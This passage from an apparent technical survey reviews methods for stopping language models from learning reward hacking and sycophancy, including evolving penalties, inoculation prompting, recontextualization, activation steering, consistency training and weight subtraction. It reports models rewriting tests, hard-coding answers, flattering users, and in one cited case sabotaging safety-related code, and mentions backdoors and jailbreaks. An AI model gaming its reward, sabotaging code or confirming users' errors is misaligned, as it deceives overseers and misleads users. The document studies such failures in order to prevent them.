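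A developer could correct every listed bias in a reward and still leave other faults. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested this with a model that acts as a mental health counsellor and a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. They measured quality separately with MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6.

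Training against the reward model alone raised the reward score throughout, but the MindEval rating peaked at 3.69 and then fell to about 3.39. The model had learned habits that the reward model scored highly. For example, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel experiment on creative writing, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt.

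The researchers had a list of 20 such habits in counselling, along with replies that showed them. They used these to build about 15,000 corrective comparisons, each between two replies to the same prompt. The preferred reply had none of the listed habits and scored high on the original reward model, while the rejected reply had at least one of the habits. They added these comparisons to the original 30,000 or so, trained a new reward model, and trained the counsellor against it.

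The MindEval rating again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Most of the habits that appeared this time were new, such as closing a conversation with a single curt word or asking about the effects of an exercise before the patient had tried it. But a few had appeared before, including asking several questions at once and restating the patient's words at length, so the extra data may not have fully removed even the known biases.

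Ordinary testing would not have predicted the failure or shown any benefit from the correction. The original reward model was right on 78.48% of test comparisons and the new one on 78.61%. Accuracy on typical replies is weak evidence of accuracy on the unusual ones that a model discovers when it searches for high scores. In this experiment, a substantial correction aimed at faults that training had exploited left others for the model to find. The experiment covers only one task and one way of retraining, so it doesn't rule out that better data could be enough.

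Baldo and colleagues respond by looking for exploits during training and penalizing them as they appear. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, described in a sentence or two. A smaller model checks every new reply against the list, and the training reward becomes

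R − 0.5 × (number of penalties that the reply triggers).

A penalty stays on the list until no sampled reply triggers it. The reward model does not change and remains the main measure of quality.

| Task and measure | Reward model alone | With evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, best point in training | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, late in training | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing, best point in training | 58.9 | 62.1 |
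| Creative writing, late in training | 56.0 | 60.8 |

The penalties delayed the decline and also raised the best score. They also helped with the retrained reward model, and when the counsellor trained on several turns of conversation at a time. The model that wrote the penalties also gave the MindEval ratings, which could have favoured the method. But when two other language models rated the same conversations, the late improvements were 0.46 and 0.64 points, at least as large as the original 0.45. None of these raters was a human clinician.

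The method needs no correct ratings, but it relies on a language model to decide what counts as a fault, and some of its choices are debatable. For example, it penalizes repeating a patient's words back, which is an ordinary counselling technique, so the penalty is useful only if the judge can distinguish normal use from excess. The method also works only on habits that are already visible in the replies. Openings with "Okay" spread just as they had without penalties until the list included a penalty that covered them.

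## Training on a flawed reward without learning the bias

A developer can also leave the reward as it is and change the conditions under which the model trains on it. For example, the developer might add "Agree with the user" to every training prompt, then remove it when the model is deployed. If the instruction already accounts for the agreement in the training answers, training should do less to make the model more agreeable in general. These methods need a description of the bias, and sometimes examples, but nobody has to work out which ratings are wrong.

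### Explaining a feature away

Bhalla and colleagues call the common idea "explaining away" a feature. Something temporary, such as an instruction, makes the feature likely during training, so the lasting change to the model doesn't have to. Let s be the instruction. Its effect on the base policy is

A(x, y) = ln π_base(y | x, s) − ln π_base(y | x),

which is positive for answers that the instruction makes more likely. Suppose that the flawed ratings have produced a fixed set of training answers with distribution q. Running the formula for the trained policy in reverse gives the reward that the model has to absorb in order to produce those answers. Leaving out a constant for each prompt, this is

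- without the instruction: r(x, y) = [ln q(y | x) − ln π_base(y | x)] / β
- with the instruction: r(x, y) − A(x, y) / β.

The instruction therefore works like a penalty on the unwanted feature, but it does not need the separate detector that an explicit penalty would use to score each answer. The model's response to the instruction determines the size of the penalty.

In the running example, the base policy agrees with a false belief in 30% of its answers, and the flawed reward raises this to 54% at β = 1. Suppose the developer trains the model on answers that agree 54% of the time. If everything the model learns with the instruction in place carries over when the instruction is removed, its odds of agreeing at use equal the base odds times the odds in the training answers, divided by the odds that the instruction alone produces.

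| Agreement of the base policy under the training prompt | Effect of training on the odds of agreement | Agreement at use |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (no instruction) | × 2.72 | 54% |
| 45% | × 1.42 | 38% |
| 54% | × 1.00 | 30% |
| 80% | × 0.29 | 11% |

A weak instruction removes only part of the bias. An instruction that produces as much agreement as the training answers contain leaves the model as agreeable as it was before training. A stronger one makes the model less agreeable than it was, because the training answers agree less often than the instructed model would. The same applies to anything else the instruction encourages, including behaviour that the developer wanted the model to learn.

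### A test with traits added to the data

Bhalla and colleagues tested four ways of explaining a feature away on Llama-3.1-8B. They chose five traits: formality, cheerfulness, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict, and a habit of working goblins into answers. For each trait, they rewrote about 87,000 responses (5%) in the Dolci fine-tuning data to show it. They also wrote new comparisons for 5% of the prompts in the preference data, in which the chosen response showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. This data taught the model all five traits. After training on the goblin data, it mentioned goblins in half of its answers on one set of benchmarks.

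The four methods change different parts of the training:

- **Prompting** adds an instruction that asks for the trait.
- **Steering** shifts the model's internal activations towards the trait.
- **Token filtering** leaves out the words that express it.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts a score for the trait from the reward, as the penalties described earlier do.

All four methods substantially reduced the traits compared with training on the altered data alone. Prompting, steering and reward shaping did so fairly consistently. Token filtering was less reliable for traits such as cheerfulness, which run through a whole answer and can't be removed by filtering out a few words.

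This was a favourable test, since the researchers had added the traits themselves and had matched examples for building a detector. The methods did less well on faults that Bhalla and colleagues had found in the original Dolci data. Trying to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold type, usually reduced other kinds as well. Only reward shaping restored refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently across models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Prompting gave no consistent improvement, and they dropped it from that experiment.

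Sycophancy was also hard to reduce. On physics questions, the best method lowered it on average, but the change was not statistically significant. On general sycophancy benchmarks, increasing the penalty only returned sycophancy to about its level before preference training, and a very large penalty reduced accuracy on other tasks. The preference data had added little general sycophancy, so the methods had little to remove.

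### Inoculation prompting

The prompting method has been studied most, under the name inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, apply it to supervised fine-tuning in four steps:

1. They write several instructions that ask for the unwanted behaviour, such as a request for code that passes the visible test but gives wrong results for anything else.
2. They give each instruction to the untrained model and measure how often the behaviour appears. The instruction that produces it most often is usually a good choice.
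3. They insert the chosen instruction into every training prompt, leave the responses unchanged, and fine-tune the model.
4. They remove the instruction when the model goes into use. They can also replace it with one that asks for good behaviour.

In their hardest coding experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B on data with no correct solutions. Each training response passed the visible test by returning exactly the expected value, without solving the problem. They counted a new solution as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. They think it still learned from the examples to follow instructions and write valid code. All four prompts worked better than training with a plain prompt and asking for a general solution only when the model was used.

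The instruction's meaning mattered, since unrelated instructions, such as a request to avoid C#, worked much worse. But one result doesn't fit the derivation above. None of the instructions made the untrained Qwen model hack, so A should have been close to zero and the instructions should have had little effect. Perhaps the model began to follow the instruction early in fine-tuning, after which the instruction could account for the remaining examples. The instructions' effect on the untrained model predicted success better in the other settings, where the correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

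*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) repeated the coding test on larger models. It used stratified inoculation, a variant of the method that adds some clean examples without the instruction. The table shows how often each model hard-coded its answers to new problems and how often its code was correct.

| Model | Hard-coded, no inoculation | Hard-coded, stratified inoculation | Correct, stratified inoculation |
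|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3% | 4.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 67.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 87.1% | 5.7% | 60.3% |

These are large effects, but the clean examples are a form of clean feedback, so the instruction may not deserve all the credit.

The results for sycophancy are weaker. Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on problems about greatest common divisors in which the user proposes an answer and the assistant praises it and works through the solution. The user is always right in the training data, so every response is accurate, but the model also learns to confirm wrong answers. Most instructions that asserted the user's answer was correct reduced this tendency, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the task. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much less well, a difference that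 a developer could not have predicted from the wording.

Training with instructions to praise the user had a narrower effect. The model then praised users less when they were wrong, but it usually still agreed with them. A developer who described the fault as flattery would therefore have reduced the praise but left most of the wrong answers in place. In Africa and Holmes's version of this test, stratified inoculation lowered the rate at which Qwen affirmed wrong answers from 29.8% to 17.7%, but OLMo's rate hardly changed (14.9% to 14.7%).

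Wichers and colleagues also studied when inoculation removes something useful. In a simple model of the method, the change in a trait at use is

k × (level in the training answers − level that the instruction produces in the untrained model),

where k is the share of the learned change that carries over once the instruction is gone. In experiments with GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1. When the training answers were both playful and brief, an instruction to be brief worked very well, and the trained model kept almost all of the playfulness with almost none of the brevity. When the answers were both empathetic and playful, an instruction to be playful also prevented the model from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic as well. Agreement could present the same problem, since an instruction to agree may also produce warmth or patience that the developer wants to keep.

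Tan and colleagues developed the method independently in 2025. According to Wichers and colleagues, Tan's group found that it reduces emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. It also reduced the effect of backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in training data. Tan's group didn't measure how well the model learned new abilities, which also matters when the flawed data is the only data.

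### Writing answers under one prompt and training under another

Inoculation prompting was designed for a fixed set of responses. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own, and an instruction to misbehave will produce more misbehaviour for the reward to reinforce. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid this. In recontextualization, the model first writes answers under a prompt that discourages the misbehaviour, and the usual flawed reward scores them. The model then trains on those answers as if they answered a prompt that permits the misbehaviour.

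The running example shows why the contrast helps. Suppose the base policy agrees with the false belief in 10% of its answers when the prompt asks for honesty. Selecting answers with the flawed reward at β = 1 raises this to 23%. The developer then pairs those answers with a prompt under which the model would agree 45% of the time. Training on these pairs lowers the odds of agreement, and if the change carries over fully, agreement under an ordinary prompt falls from 30% to 14%. The reward still favours agreement, but its effect is smaller than the contrast between the two prompts.

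Azarbal and colleagues report that recontextualization prevented models from becoming sycophantic. It also prevented them from writing code to satisfy incorrect tests, overwriting the function that evaluates their code, and satisfying an evaluation's criteria at the expense of the answer's quality. The models could still give useful answers afterwards.

Recontextualization can still reduce the reward the model earns. Common reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the model wrote each answer in response to the prompt it trains on, which isn't true here. The model also practises giving honest answers to prompts that permit dishonest ones, which could make it follow instructions less closely in general. The method is worth these drawbacks if the reward would otherwise teach the misbehaviour, but it has little benefit if the reward already reliably discourages it.

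Like inoculation, Harris and colleagues' evaluation-conditioned training adds information to the training prompt. Inoculation tries to cut the link between the flawed reward and ordinary use, whereas evaluation-conditioned training keeps that link and tries to teach the model how the rewarded answer changes with the quality of the evaluation. Each training prompt carries a label that describes the evaluator. At use, the developer sets the label to describe a better evaluator than any in training. This requires feedback of varying and known quality, and it relies on the model extrapolating correctly. The approach still seems to be at an early stage, given the uneven results of the arithmetic test described earlier.

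### Changing activations during training

A developer can also supply the unwanted feature inside the model. Steering uses a direction v in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, often found by subtracting average activations on neutral answers from those on answers that show the trait. During training, the developer replaces the activations h at one layer with

h + m v,

where m sets the strength. The steered model is already inclined towards the trait, so the training data exerts less pressure to increase it. The developer stops steering when training ends. Chen and colleagues proposed this in *Persona Vectors* (2025), a study of directions that correspond to traits of character.

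Bhalla and colleagues adapt the idea to direct preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Let ΔA be the amount by which steering favours the chosen response on the same scale. With β as defined here, the loss for each comparison is

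−ln σ(Δ/β + λΔA),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and λ sets how much the steering counts. If the ratings imply that the agreeing response leads by one point, and steering already supplies λΔA = 1, the best value of Δ is zero. The model fits the ratings without becoming more agreeable.

To steer a finished model, the developer pushes its activations away from the trait, which is the opposite of the direction used during training. This has to be done whenever the model runs, and it can disturb answers in which the trait was never a problem. If steering during training succeeds, the model needs no steering afterwards.

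Training can also counteract the steering. Bhalla and colleagues first tried to strengthen refusals of harmful requests by steering the model as it trained on the chosen responses. Adding the refusal direction had less effect after training than before, which suggests that training had partly cancelled the intervention. Steering on the rejected responses worked better. Training on the ratings in those comparisons taught the model not to refuse, and the steering accounted for that effect.

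In concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) remove a concept from the model's activations during training, so the model has to fit the data without it. Steering instead provides the concept temporarily. When the concept is a single direction, CAFT uses the same operation as Fein and colleagues' edit of reward models, but applies it to the model being trained. Ablation should work best when something else, such as correctness, could also explain the ratings. If the ratings do depend on agreement, the model may find another way to represent it. Steering and ablation both need a direction that separates the bias from useful behaviour, and Fein and colleagues could not find one for sycophancy in reward models.

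### Conflicting results in reinforcement learning

The derivation for inoculation prompting assumes a fixed set of training answers. In reinforcement learning, the instructed model writes new answers, and the reward still gives each agreeing answer its extra point. If training solved the standard objective exactly, it would multiply the odds of agreement by exp(β) from whatever level the instruction had produced, so the model would learn the same amount with any instruction. Inoculation could then help only if the model tied what it learned to the instruction, or if the instruction made the behaviour so common that few other answers were left to compare it with.

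Something like this seems to have happened in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026). The model has to combine numbers to reach a target, for example 6, 83, 96 and 10 to reach 57. It returns two files, its solution and the test that checks it. It earns the reward if the test passes, so it can also earn the reward by rewriting the test to accept anything. The true reward is easy to compute, but training never uses it.

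Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% were hacks. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B hacked more than 96% of the problems. They then added a sentence describing the loophole to each prompt and repeated the reinforcement learning. The model used the loophole nearly every time during training, but almost never after they removed the sentence. Qwen3-8B behaved the same way.

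With inoculation, the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B legitimately solved fell early in training and recovered only partly, possibly because a model that exploits the loophole on nearly every problem gets little practice solving them. Two alternatives did better. Subtracting a penalty for each detected hack allowed the true reward to keep improving. Removing the hacked solutions before fine-tuning kept hacking near zero and gave the highest true reward, about 0.78. But the penalty requires a detector for altered files and the filter requires an exact check of every solution, while the inoculation prompt requires only a description of the loophole.

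Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found much weaker protection. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that would accept a test function the model had written. They tested each trained model under four system prompts, including one that forbade hacking. The table gives the lowest and highest averages across those prompts.

| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
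|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3–43.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.3–45.4% | 41.8–54.7% |
| With an inoculation prompt | 37.8–40.0% | 23.3–45.1% |
| With an ordinary KL penalty | 38.9–42.0% | 0% |
| With persona-preserving regularization | 42.7–45.1% | 0–0.2% |

The inoculation prompt worked best when the model was used without a system prompt, but even then the results varied greatly between runs (average 23.3%, standard deviation 17.4 points). It also lost most of the gain in accuracy. Africa and Holmes cite Wong and colleagues (2026) as another case of only partial protection in reinforcement learning. This isn't fully independent evidence, because Zhao and colleagues took their training environment from earlier work by Wong and two co-authors.

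Several differences could explain the conflict. Khalifa and colleagues described the exact exploit, which their models had already encountered in fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues' model had not hacked before reinforcement learning and had to discover how to during it. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so a developer can't yet predict which result a new training run will resemble.

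Anthropic has nevertheless used inoculation prompting in production. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) applied it to reward hacking in the company's reinforcement learning, where there was also concern that hacking would lead to other misbehavior. Khalifa and colleagues recount that Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic's 2026 reports describe using inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup against this kind of spread in Claude Mythos Preview. Using it as a backup is sensible because its results vary so much.

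### When the behaviour comes back

An inoculated model may still have learned the unwanted behaviour and show it when given the right prompt. Wichers and colleagues found that two of their six models became more likely to misbehave when asked to. Africa and Holmes tested this on models trained to give reckless advice about subjects such as extreme sports and finance. After stratified inoculation, the original instruction produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions in 12 to 32% of cases. They also cite Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that sentences similar in form to the instruction can trigger the behaviour even when they mean the opposite.

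Africa and Holmes try to solve this with an instruction that nobody can type. They add a new token to the model's vocabulary, the set of text units it reads and writes. They train the token's numerical representation to stand for the unwanted trait while the rest of the model stays fixed, using about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the trait and one without. They then use the token as the inoculation prompt during fine-tuning and delete it before the model is deployed.

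In the tests with reckless advice, typing the English instruction now produced misaligned answers in at most 8% of cases. For Qwen trained on extreme sports, the rate was 0.1%, down from 32% with stratified inoculation. But the method only hides the behaviour. An attacker with access to the model's weights could find strings that brought back much of it in Gemma and some of it in OLMo. The method also failed on sycophancy, where Qwen affirmed wrong answers 27.4% of the time, only slightly less than the 29.8% without any inoculation.

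Ward and colleagues (2026) developed an alternative called GRAFT, which sends the updates from flagged examples into a separate set of parameters and deletes those parameters after training. In Africa and Holmes's comparison on the advice tasks, GRAFT let through less of the unwanted trait than their own method did, but on two of the three models it also kept less of what the data was meant to teach. GRAFT also requires someone to flag the examples, which flawed feedback often makes difficult.

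Another objection is that inoculation may work partly because the model is trained under a fixed prompt. What a model learns under one prompt may stay partly tied to that prompt, whether or not the prompt mentions the behaviour. Africa and Holmes cite Riché and Warncke (2026) for this view, and Zhao and colleagues provide evidence that fits it. They fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours under 15 different system prompts. When the prompt cast the model as a playful mentor, the sycophancy it learned was 26 points more common under that prompt than under others. Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread much more widely to other prompts.

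A behaviour was generally more confined to its training prompt when that prompt moved the model's internal state further from its default. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. This can't fully explain inoculation, since Wichers and colleagues' unrelated instructions worked much worse than relevant ones. Still, given this correlation, experiments should compare an inoculation prompt with an equally unusual unrelated prompt as well as with no prompt.

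An inoculation prompt may also protect less well if the model has already learned the same fault under ordinary conditions. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to hack without a system prompt, and then trained it to hack under particular prompts, the gap between the training prompt and other prompts shrank from 51.0 points to 5.8. Such earlier learning is usual with sycophancy, much of which is present before preference training begins.

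Finally, the developer has to be able to name the behaviour, sometimes in detail. The reinforcement learning prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) lists specific hacks, such as a program that exits before any test can run, and one version adds that hacking counts as helpful in this case. Nobody could have written that list before seeing the hacks. Auditing the ratings can supply a description of a bias, but a slightly wrong description can leave the main fault in place, as happened with praise and agreement.

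Zhao and colleagues' persona-preserving regularization avoids this requirement. The model trains on the flawed reward under one system prompt. An added penalty keeps its answers without a system prompt close to those it gave before training:

total loss = reinforcement learning loss + w · KL(trained model without a system prompt ‖ original model without a system prompt).

They set w to 0.05. The new penalty prevented hacking and kept the gain in accuracy, without any description of the exploit. An ordinary KL penalty, which restrains the model under the training prompt itself, also prevented hacking but lost most of that gain. With the new penalty, hacking almost disappeared even under the training prompt, perhaps because the penalty made the model less likely to discover the exploit.

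The penalty worked in this case because the original model never hacked. The penalty preserves whatever the model did before training, so it would push a model that already agreed with 30% of false beliefs to keep doing so.

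## Repairing a model that has already learned the bias

A developer may discover a bias only after training has finished, sometimes in a model that another company released without the ratings used to train it. The developer then has to start the repair from the model itself. One approach trains the model on its own better answers, since a model that wrongly agrees with a user often answers correctly when nobody has suggested an answer. Another deliberately makes the bias worse, measures how the model's weights change, and moves them in the opposite direction.

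### Answering as if the user had no opinion

Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way with and without an irrelevant cue in the prompt. If the cue is the user's opinion, one training example takes three steps:

1. The developer asks a plain question, such as "What is 2+2? (A) 5, (B) 4", and the model answers B.
2. The developer puts an opinion in front of the same question: "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
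3. The developer fine-tunes the model to give its earlier answer, B, to this longer prompt.

Consistency training doesn't require the developer to know the correct answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 harder questions right when asked plainly, but only 50 when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the training worked perfectly, the second score would rise to 80. The other 20 answers would stay wrong, because the model would learn to repeat the answers it gives when asked plainly, including its mistakes.

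This method can also reduce sycophancy that was there before preference training, which a penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour cannot do. It resembles recontextualization, which also takes answers written under a better prompt and trains the model to give them under a worse one, but it needs no reward.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tested the method on GPT-3.5-Turbo. When a user suggested an answer, the model often wrote step-by-step reasoning in favour of it without mentioning the suggestion. They trained the model on 10,000 examples, each pairing a prompt that contained a suggestion with a response to the same question asked without one. They chose the suggested answers at random, so some were right and the model couldn't succeed by always rejecting them. They also added 10,000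 ordinary instructions, with responses from the same model, to preserve its general behaviour.

The table shows how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it towards that answer. The "Are you sure?" and answer-order rows instead show how often the model changed its answer. The control model was trained on its own responses to plain prompts.

| Source of the bias | Before | Control | Consistency training |
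|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| A black square marks the right answer in earlier examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the two answers being compared | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight biases left out of training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

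The bias used in training fell by 86%, and the others by 37% on average. The method may therefore reduce some biases the developer hasn't noticed, although the effect varies widely between biases. Varying the wording of the suggestion helped, since with a single phrasing the other biases fell by only 20% on average.

Consistency training also reduced errors that raters would find hard to catch. Chua and colleagues reviewed responses on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found that the share arguing coherently for the wrong answer favoured by the prompt fell from 27.2% to 15.1% after training. Accuracy on plain questions fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, about as much as in the control. Accuracy also fell, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake exactly.

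### Matching internal activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the same method to newer models and compared it with a version that trains internal activations instead of words. They had first tried copying activations without training. As Gemma 2 2B read a question with a wrong suggestion, they replaced its activations with those from the same question without the suggestion. The model had avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time. Replacing the activations raised this to 86%, or to 65% when they did so at only one layer.

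Activation consistency training makes this change permanent. Its loss is

average over t and l of ‖ h(t, l; prompt with opinion) − h₀(t, l; plain prompt) ‖².

Here h is the activation of the model being trained at token t and layer l, and h₀ is the activation of the original model. The h₀ values stay fixed, so training can lower the loss only by making the model process the prompt with the opinion more like the plain prompt. The average covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because training on all positions was unstable. This version needs no written answers.

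The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

| Model | Before | Trained on outputs | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The two versions worked about equally well on sycophancy, and accuracy on plain MMLU questions changed by at most 2.5 points. They seem to work differently inside the model, since training on outputs made the activations for the two prompts less alike.

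Using the model's own answers as targets mattered. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it avoided the user's wrong answer less often than before training (81.4%).

In this experiment, the user preferred a wrong answer in every training pair. The sycophancy test also used wrong suggestions, so a model that had learned to distrust users would have scored well. Choosing wrong answers for the user also requires an answer key, whereas Chua and colleagues didn't need one because they chose suggestions at random.

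### When consistency training can work

The developer has to know which cue triggers the fault and be able to remove it from the prompt. A bias towards long answers has no such cue. If flawed ratings have taught a model to write 400 words where 150 would do, it does so whether or not the user states an opinion. The answer to the plain prompt is then as long as the answer it is meant to correct, so training on it doesn't make the model's answers shorter. The developer could ask for brevity when generating the targets, but that would also shorten answers that need to be long.

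Chua and colleagues had the same difficulty with answer order. Two answers always appear in some order, so every version of the prompt contains the cue, and consistency training did no better than the control. Some false beliefs are also hard to remove from a prompt. The question "Why can cattle fly?" assumes that cattle can fly, and removing that assumption leaves nothing to ask.

Removing a cue can also remove evidence. A user who says "I think it's B, because the label gives the dose in milligrams" supplies a fact as well as an opinion. If the developer strips out the whole sentence, training teaches the model to ignore both. Irpan and colleagues mention the risk that a model will learn to ignore too much, but they found only small effects on instruction-following in their tests.

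Consistency training also requires the model's answer to the plain prompt to be good. When Irpan and colleagues used it against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests, they kept only requests that the model refused without the jailbreak. Otherwise, they could have trained the model to comply with harmful requests whether or not the prompt contained a jailbreak.

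Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on models that were already sycophantic. They made open models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user was always right and the assistant confirmed the answer. They then applied consistency training and measured how often the models confirmed wrong answers. Training on activations raised that rate by 18.8 percentage points on average and lowered it in only two of 20 runs. Training on outputs raised it by 10.0 points on average but lowered it in seven of 20 runs, so the direction of that effect is less certain.

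The same two methods reduced reward hacking by about 50 points in other models the researchers had trained to hack, so consistency training doesn't strengthen every fault. Africa and Mani think sycophancy grew because the models' answers to plain prompts already contained it. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a plain request to find a common divisor includes no answer from the user for the model to confirm. Perhaps the models carried over a habit of praise and validation.

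The effect of consistency training also depended on the starting model's earlier training. It raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models that had only been pretrained, but hardly changed it (−0.2 points) in versions already trained as assistants. A developer should therefore read a sample of the answers to plain prompts before using them as targets.

### Subtracting a change in the weights

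Sometimes a developer can't produce good answers but can easily produce bad ones. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, use bad examples to work out which way the flawed data moved a model. They start with the flawed model's weights θ and fine-tune it briefly on a small set that contains only corrupted examples, which gives new weights θ_bad. They then compute

τ = θ_bad − θ

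and

θ_repaired = θ − ατ,

where α sets how far to move in the opposite direction. The examples don't have to come from the original training data, but they must contain the same kind of error.

The method treats the weight change from training on partly corrupted data as the sum of a useful change and a harmful one. Suppose training moved the weights 3 units toward greater skill and 1 unit toward the corruption. If fine-tuning on bad examples adds 0.1 units of skill and 0.5 of corruption, subtracting twice that change removes the corruption and leaves 2.8 units of skill. But if the bad examples also teach 0.5 units of skill, the same subtraction leaves only 2. The method therefore works best when the bad examples teach little besides the corruption.

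Mozafari and colleagues also choose α without clean labels. If the fault is a backdoor, they take the smallest value at which the hidden trigger works on no more than 1% of the examples. If the fault is wrong labels, they look for the value at which the model predicts the same class for images it represents similarly. They add a penalty to rule out models that put every image into a few classes.

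They tested the method on image classifiers. With CLIP, a pretrained vision model, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the results included:

- **Random errors.** After training with 60% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 51.9%. Subtraction raised it to 91.8%, compared with 98.4% for a model trained only on the correctly labelled images.
- **Systematic errors.** When 40% of the images in certain classes carried the label of one particular other class, accuracy was 83.1%. Subtraction raised it to about 95%, again compared with 98.4%.

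Fine-tuning on a clean version of the same small set often worked better, giving 94.2% in the test with random errors and 96.4% in the test with systematic ones. But it didn't remove backdoors at all, because clean images never contain the trigger, so training on them didn't change the model's response to the trigger. Subtraction almost eliminated the backdoors, with little loss of accuracy.

The method recovered much less when the network had no pretraining, closing an average of 34.7% of the gap to a model trained on clean data, perhaps because useful and harmful changes are harder to separate in such a network. It also recovered less when the researchers had to guess the pattern of errors. On Clothing1M, a dataset with naturally occurring label errors, they used 1,000 randomly mislabelled images to stand in for the real mistakes. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.3%, compared with 71.6% after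 fine-tuning on a small set with correct labels.

To apply this to sycophancy, a developer could write answers that endorse claims known to be false. Writing them is much easier than finding the ratings that rewarded agreement, but they would also contain courtesy and ordinary agreement, so they might not isolate the fault. The developer would also have to test each value of α on true claims, since too large a value could make the model contradict users who are right.

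There is some evidence that a small change to the weights, made without training, can reduce sycophancy. Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, studied eleven open language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In ten of them, shrinking the strongest direction in one weight matrix made the model choose the user's answer less often in a forced choice, and enlarging it had the opposite effect. This result is hard to reconcile with Irpan and colleagues' finding that replacing activations at one layer helped much less than replacing them at all layers, although they may not have picked the layer that mattered most. A forced choice is also a narrower test than a conversation.

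### Searching for a repair automatically

With so many possible repairs, a developer could have AI agents search for one that works. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a project for Anthropic's fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this for ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, and trained a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. They couldn't train the model on benchmark questions or on answers from a stronger model.

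Like the PGR, the score for one benchmark is the share of a gap that a method closes, in this case the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that makes no progress on any one benchmark scores zero overall, so it can't score well by improving only the easiest one.

For sycophancy, the agents' best method closed an average of 26.4% of the gap across three benchmarks. It closed 67.7% on a test of biased feedback about users' work and 33.3% on a test of judgements about personal conflicts. Both figures are above the average, so the agents made the least progress on the third benchmark, where users suggest answers to questions and a sycophantic model gives up a correct answer.

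Most of the proposed methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, much as consistency training does. The training objective mattered more than the data. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers closed at most 6.0% of the gap. Adding an objective that trains the model to match another version of itself word by word, including the probabilities of words it didn't choose, raised this to 18.7%. The best method first steered that other version away from sycophancy. These figures come from single runs on one model with 2 billion parameters.

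For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods remained effective on larger models. They outperformed the best of 30 proposals from 28 experienced researchers on the seven faults those proposals covered. However, the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150.

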